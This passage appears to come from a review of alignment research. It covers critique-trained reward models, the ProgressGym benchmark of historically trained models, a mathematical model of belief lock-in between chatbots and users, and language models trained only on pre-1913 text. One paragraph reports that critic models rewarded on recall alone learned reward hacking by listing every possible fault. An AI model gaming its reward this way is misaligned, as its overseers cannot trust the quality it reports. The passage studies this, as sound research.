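The exact percentages are uncertain. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it overlapped too little with the main points of the human one, so they may have rejected valid critiques that raised different points. On 49 examples they labelled by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 92 percent of the time when it compared critiques with the human ones, but only 73 percent of the time when it judged them without a human critique.

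The remedy gives extra reward to a critique that resembles a human one, but only if the choice is also correct. A second model estimates this extra reward for examples that have no human critique. The 7B model averaged 61.6 percent on seven tests without the extra reward. The paper reports an average of 64.8 percent with it, but the seven individual scores average 63.4, so the gain was about 2 points. The model's critiques also used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

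Wang and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how closely a model's critique matches a human's. They report that rewarding only recall, the share of the human's points that the model also makes, tended to lead to reward hacking. A model could raise its recall by listing every fault it can think of, but the F1 score also penalises points the human did not make.

Another option is to judge a critique by its effects. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for a critic, based on how good the critique looks, whether the revised answer improves, or both. Rewarding appearance alone could favor critiques that sound useful but don't help. Rewarding improvement alone could credit the critic for improvements the writer would have made anyway, as often happened in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment. The combined reward also depends on whether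 the revision fixed the weakness that the critique identified.

### Critiques and labels on the same data

The clearest test of what critiques add comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*. They trained reward models on 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 also had human critiques. A helper model learned from those critiques to write a checklist for any pair of answers, and a second helper checked the reward model's critique against it. If the critique covers m points correctly, omits u and gets e wrong, its score is

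2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that gets three points right, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. As in Wang and colleagues' method, this score counts only when the reward model chooses the right answer. If all its attempts at a pair of answers fail, the model tries again with the checklist, but without the label showing which answer people preferred.

With Gemma3-12B as the reward model, average accuracy on seven tests was 70.3 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for training on the labels alone. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, it was 69.2 percent compared with 65.9. Imitating the human critiques through SFT was less reliable, raising the Gemma model's accuracy from 63.1 to 65.2 percent but lowering the Qwen model's from 62.9 to 61.4. Learning from language feedback may have the same problem because it trains its critic by imitation, although writing useful suggestions is a different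 task from choosing between two answers.

Li and colleagues then used the Gemma reward models to train a 4B chatbot. The reward model trained only on labels lowered the chatbot's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 84.8 to 83.7 percent. The reward model also trained on critiques raised the score from 84.8 to 87.1 percent. The chatbot trained with that model also led on two tests of general answers, by about 2 points each.

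These gains required human critiques for only a fifth of the pairs. In a separate experiment with the Qwen model, Li and colleagues tried 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques while keeping all 60,000 labels. Accuracy and critique quality improved with more critiques, and even the first 3,000 helped.

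## Can models trained on historical texts simulate moral progress?

The group's ProgressGym project studies how values change over time, while preference labels and written critiques record only what people think when they write them. It uses models trained on text from nine centuries as stand-ins for people of the past, and tests whether an AI system can keep up with their changing values or anticipate the next change. The models reflect historical values only weakly, and two of the three tests rest on the assumption that later values are better. ProgressGym therefore doesn't yet simulate moral progress, although later work offers better ways to build the models it needs.

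### How values could get stuck

If a company in 1750 had trained a chatbot with RLHF, most of its annotators would have accepted slavery, so the chatbot would have treated slavery as normal. Some of the users who read its answers would then have supplied the next round of preference labels. Through this feedback loop, value lock-in could entrench even mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

In *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, a funding proposal that raised no money, Qiu argues that permanent lock-in could be as bad as extinction because humanity would lose most of the value of its future and current suffering would continue. He thinks lock-in could happen even with existing chatbots, because they have so many uses and have changed people's opinions in psychological studies. Those studies are evidence that chatbots influence people, but they don't show that the influence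 would be permanent.

Qiu's remedy is progress alignment, meaning any method that lets a model follow or anticipate changes in human values. He describes three routes. Developers could keep updating a model's values, use AI to reason about moral philosophy or to question people about their views, or design a new kind of training that allows for moral change from the start. ProgressGym mainly explores the first route.

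### Nine centuries of text

Qiu and colleagues collected 38GB of text dated from 1221 to 2022. The last column of the table is calculated from the number of documents and their average length.

| Collection | Documents | Years | Share of text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 1770–2010 | 11 |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 1221–2011 | 3 |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 1473–1865 | 18 |
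| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 1710–2022 | 69 |

More than two thirds of the text is legal or administrative. Only Project Gutenberg has texts from before 1473, so the models for the 13th and 14th centuries depend on a small part of a collection of 3,130 documents.

Simple rules removed about 15 percent of the characters, including long runs of symbols. Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, then corrected scanning errors, cut notes by later editors and translated old or foreign texts into modern English. This made the texts usable, but the model may also have modernised some of their attitudes. The cleaning also seems to have missed some later additions. A published sample dated 1269, a work about Saint Francis, still has a modern transcriber's note at the top.

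The researchers started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and continued pretraining each on one century's text at a time, which gave 18 models. They fine-tuned these models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had judged timeless and free of moral opinions. They ran the benchmark only with the 8B models because their computing power was limited.

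### Nineteen numbers for a model's values

Qiu and colleagues describe a model's values with 19 numbers, based on 5,104 questions. Ten measure how closely the model follows rules such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". Five cover concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity, and four cover traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated" worldviews.

In one question, a university student has missed a graded assignment and can either accept having missed it or invent a family tragedy. The researchers word each question in several ways and average the probability that the model chooses a given answer. They add that average to the dimensions the question is about.

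They compare two models by the cosine similarity of their lists of numbers, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squares. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional.

The published formula doesn't allow any of the 19 numbers to be negative, which pushes similarities up. For example, two models with values (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.9) disagree sharply on the first and third values, yet their similarity is 1.15/1.31, or 0.88. A high score should therefore be compared with the score an unchanged model would get.

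The questions also come largely from modern questionnaires. One concerns a discovery about the origin of the universe, and one of its four answer choices is a mechanical universe driven by chance. It's hard to know what a 13th-century person's answer would mean, even if a model could supply it.

### Hidden values and three tasks

The formal setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions made with incomplete information. The hidden state is what people value. The AI system acts by sending them a question or request, then observes their reply. A transition rule determines how their values change by the next step, and a utility function scores the whole sequence. In ProgressGym, each step is a century, and that century's model simulates the people.

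The three tasks use different transition rules and scores:

- In PG-Follow, values change as they did in the historical models, whatever the AI system does. The score is its similarity to the current century's model, added up over the steps.
- In PG-Predict, values change in the same way, but the AI system earns more for resembling later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the AI system also influences people. The researchers fine-tune the human stand-in first on answers from the next century's model and then on the AI system's answers. They score the stand-in by its resemblance to later centuries.

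For PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve, the score at each step is

Σₘ maxₖ≥ₘ sₖ

where sₖ is the similarity to century k. For each century m, the formula takes the highest similarity to that century or any later one. Suppose there were three centuries, with similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in order. The best match is the last century, so it counts three times and the score is 2.7. If the similarities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be only 2.4.

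The stated maximum is 8 for PG-Follow and 45 for the other two tasks. Comparing nine centuries at each of eight steps would give a maximum of 72, so the experiments must have used fewer comparisons than the formula implies.

PG-Coevolve has a more serious problem. It is supposed to model the feedback loop behind lock-in, but in the published pseudocode the AI system learns from the original historical models rather than from the people it has influenced. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, they did not include that feedback loop.

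### Following and extrapolating

Qiu and colleagues tested two families of methods. One family, lifelong methods, applies RLHF or DPO again in every century, using that century's preferences. Its iterative version starts from the model aligned in the previous century, and its independent version starts from the original model each time.

Extrapolative methods first predict future preferences and then train on the prediction. The simplest prediction continues a straight line. If x is the strength of a preference, the change from this century to the next should equal the change from the last century to this one:

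(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = 0

so xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁, or twice the latest value minus the one before. If 30 percent of people opposed a practice in one century and 50 percent in the next, the prediction is 70 percent. Two centuries later it would be 110 percent, which shows how quickly a straight line can fail.

ProgressGym scores each preference +1 or −1, depending on which of two answers the century's model ranks higher. It then doubles the latest score and subtracts the previous one. A preference that stayed at +1 gives 2 − 1 = 1 and appears once in the training data, while one that moved from −1 to +1 gives 2 + 1 = 3 and appears three times, so recent changes get more weight.

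The paper is inconsistent about which value of M gives the straight line. Its main equation sets the M-th difference to zero, so M = 1 would predict no change and M = 2 would give the straight line. But its theorem fits a polynomial of degree M through the latest M + 1 centuries, so M = 1 would give the straight line. A footnote treats lifelong alignment as M = 0, which is consistent with the theorem.

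By the theorem, the method with M = 2 fits a curve through three centuries and predicts the preference two centuries ahead as 6xₙ − 8xₙ₋₁ + 3xₙ₋₂. Suppose people accepted slavery in one century and rejected it in the next two, giving preferences against it of −1, +1 and +1. The formula gives 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong return to accepting slavery. Any preference that changed during the three centuries gets a strength of at least 5, and the researchers cap the number of copies at five.

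### What the benchmark found

The table shows the published scores. "Previous" means each round continued from the last aligned model, and "original" means it started afresh. A dash marks a combination the researchers skipped.

| Method | Starting model | Follow: RLHF | Follow: DPO | Predict: RLHF | Predict: DPO | Coevolve: RLHF | Coevolve: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Previous | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | – | – |
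| Lifelong | Original | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 | 38.65 | 36.65 |
| Extrapolative, M = 1 | Previous | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 | – | – |
| Extrapolative, M = 1 | Original | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 | Failed | 36.54 |
| Extrapolative, M = 2 | Previous | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 | – | – |
| Extrapolative, M = 2 | Original | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 | Failed | 38.96 |

The very low RLHF scores come largely from models that could no longer follow instructions after repeated training. A round with no usable answers scored zero in the first two tasks, and two RLHF methods failed completely in PG-Coevolve. The RLHF columns therefore measure how well each method avoided breaking the model as much as how well it tracked values.

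DPO was much more stable, and extrapolation didn't improve its results on the prediction task. Following current values scored 31.68, compared with 31.33 for M = 1 and 30.07 for M = 2. The M = 2 method led in PG-Coevolve by about 2 points. With one score for each setting and no result for an untrained model, it's impossible to tell which of these small differences matter.

The inconsistent definition of M makes the table harder to interpret. If the experiments followed the main equation, the M = 1 method was the same as lifelong alignment. The DPO scores for the two are indeed almost equal. But the gap between 4.28 and 6.24 for RLHF on PG-Follow would then be due to chance alone, and most of the other differences in the table would be too small to mean anything.

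Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They offer hypotheses for others to test, but few people seem to have done so. One hypothesis is that DPO suits progress alignment better than RLHF, based on DPO winning 13 of 15 comparisons. ProgressGym was a NeurIPS 2024 spotlight paper, but Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source code, listed only 22 stars and three forks for it in May 2025, with no new code since March.

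### Do the models hold historical values?

Every historical model began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens of mostly modern text. The historical data total about a billion tokens per century, so the models' outputs could easily reflect modern attitudes, especially if models are elastic.

A published example suggests that models trained on historical texts can retain a modern perspective. When asked how God relates to the king, the 70B model for the 13th century replied that "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This answer describes monarchy from the outside, as a modern encyclopedia does. A subject of Henry III would have had little reason to survey beliefs across many monarchies.

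The measurements are also discouraging. Models of distant centuries differed more in their worldviews than models of neighbouring ones, as they should, but all nine were very similar on moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic morality has stayed stable throughout history, but the similarity could equally arise because all the models were built from the same starting model. The researchers acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends, and they trained a second set to try to improve it.

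The historical sources have limits that better training wouldn't fix. In the 13th century few people could write, and only some of what they wrote survives. Court records show what judges decided, which may differ from what most people thought was right. Nearly all the documents are in English, so even a perfect model of them would leave out most of the world's moral history.

The mix of sources changes over time as well. The researchers used GPT-4's ratings of sample texts to train a statistical model that scored the whole collection for traits such as religiosity. Religiosity peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th, a pattern they connect to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But the legal collection begins in 1710, and adding many court documents would make the texts less religious even if nobody's beliefs had changed. Qiu and colleagues list this kind of shift among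 their limitations and suggest reweighting the data.

### Does later mean better?

PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve give higher scores to models that more closely resemble later centuries, so any change that occurred counts as progress. If slavery had returned in the 21st century, a model that anticipated this would have scored higher.

In their ethics statement, Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no assumption about the direction of progress. It is neutral in that they didn't choose which values should win, but scoring later values higher does assume a direction. Elsewhere in the paper they cite studies as showing a positive trend toward "ideal morality", which is not a neutral claim. PG-Follow avoids the problem because it measures only whether a model keeps up with changes in values.

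One objection is that people will always tend to see history as progress. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that modern values shaped the people who now judge the past, so it is trivial that history has moved toward values they approve of. The change may also have depended on accidents. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if the Second World War had ended differently, they could be more authoritarian. A model trained only on what actually happened can't distinguish a reliable tendency toward modern values from luck.

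History also contains changes for the worse. Forethought gives the example of factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. A 19th-century stand-in that moved toward present-day attitudes to meat would gain points in PG-Coevolve. Past improvement also doesn't guarantee future improvement. People who suffered discrimination often won rights by organising and protesting, but chickens can't do this, and future digital minds might be designed never to complain.

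Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The evolution of moral progress*, defend the idea of moral progress without treating every change as an improvement. They criticize earlier theorists, both liberal and conservative, for relying on poorly supported assumptions about psychology and society. Their central example of progress is the growth of inclusivist morality, in which people extend moral concern beyond their own group. According to the Freedom Center's summary of the book, the same framework explains regression to "tribalistic" attitudes that evolution has not fixed in human nature. Buchanan and Powell think progress is likely only under some conditions.

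On this account, ProgressGym has two gaps. First, none of its 19 dimensions directly measures whom people think a moral rule protects. A medieval lord and a modern judge may both accept the rule "do not kill" but disagree about whom it protects. Second, it extrapolates values without representing the conditions that change them, such as war, wealth or political institutions. If progress depends on those conditions, two centuries with the same values could change in opposite directions.

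Qiu and colleagues recognise that the hardest part is deciding what to reward. Their conference slides describe the reward as some measure of moral progress, followed by the question "but what exactly?" They propose combining historical data with reflection, for example by having AI systems help with moral philosophy. One model for this is "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

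Reflection could also help with new concepts, which Qiu and colleagues consider a main force in moral progress. Extrapolation can strengthen or reverse a preference between two existing answers, but it can't add an answer nobody has thought of. However, reflection requires a standard for telling a moral insight from a plausible mistake, so researchers would still have to defend a view of what progress is.

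### From moral history to feedback loops

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) returned to the danger ProgressGym was meant to address. They asked whether people and chatbots can reinforce each other's beliefs until a population becomes confident in something false.

Their mathematical model has N − 1 people and one AI system, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step each person makes a noisy observation, and the AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back. The AI system gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI system's belief a weight of λ₂. The estimates lock in to a false value if

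(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The cause is double counting. Each person treats the AI system's belief as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's own belief. One unit of confidence becomes λ₁ units in the AI system and then λ₁λ₂ units in each of the N − 1 people. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, each round trip multiplies existing confidence by 4, and five round trips multiply it by 1,024. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so they soon have almost no effect on beliefs, and the early errors remain.

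Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak because, with 100 people, both weights need only exceed 0.1. This threshold assumes that the AI system adds up people's confidence. If the system averages their beliefs instead, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI system more than themselves. The researchers do note that trust tends to fall as groups grow. The model also assumes a true value that people can observe, so it fits factual beliefs better than moral ones.

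In a simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see all their opinions. After 200 rounds, their views had clustered near one extreme on each of four topics. This shows that this feedback loop can produce agreement among language models told to trust an authority. People have other sources of information, however, and copies of one model may drift toward opinions it already favoured.

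The researchers also looked for lock-in among real users, in 837,989 conversations from a public ChatGPT site. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger result is that the trend on the main measure turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to new model versions. Most other causes would be unlikely to change so abruptly.

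For individual heavy users, all six measures also pointed downward after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why variety dropped, and they call for randomised experiments. The measure tracks topics better than opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may use the same concepts, and a person who starts asking about tax law adds variety without changing any belief.

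### Models that have never read a modern book

The most direct way to keep modern values out of a historical model is to train it from scratch on period texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, training the 7.24-billion-parameter TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They did so because a modern model that seems to predict a historical change may just be repeating what was in its training data, a concern that applies equally to ProgressGym.

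Luo and colleagues built a new tokenizer from the old texts and removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. Instruction training was harder, because modern example answers would bring modern language back in. They accepted an answer only if all its words, apart from common function words, came from a passage written before 1913. A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the first 1,000 questions, which people then checked for knowledge from after that period.

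To test the cutoff, they gave models descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how many bits per byte each model needed to encode them. This applies the compression idea from the elasticity paper, and a higher number means the model predicted the text less well. Historical models' numbers rose for events after their cutoffs, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's stayed comparatively flat. The same test on ProgressGym's models would show how much knowledge of later centuries they retain.

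Leaks are hard to prevent even with this approach. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

Period models are also less capable than modern ones. TypewriterLM scored 43.3 percent on an easy science test, compared with 77.4 percent for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of the gap comes from questions about science unknown in 1913. But a weak model may also misunderstand a moral dilemma, and its answer would then reveal little about the values in its training text.

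Other projects begin to fill the gaps in time and language. Ranke-4B, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists among its predecessors, is a series of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* trains models from scratch on Polish texts from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does similar work with Classical Chinese. With these models, researchers can compare moral change across languages instead of treating English texts as representative of all humanity.

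None of this solves the shortage of early text. Most of TypewriterLM's data dates from the 19th century, and 97.7 percent comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Researchers can't train a model of similar size for the 13th century or obtain a sample of what ordinary people thought.

A more realistic project would cover a shorter period with many closely spaced cutoffs. Researchers could fit a prediction method to models with cutoffs from 1800 to 1880, use it to predict the 1900 and 1920 models' answers, and compare its accuracy with that of assuming no change. This would test whether historical text helps predict changes in printed opinion. Researchers would still need moral argument to decide which changes were improvements.
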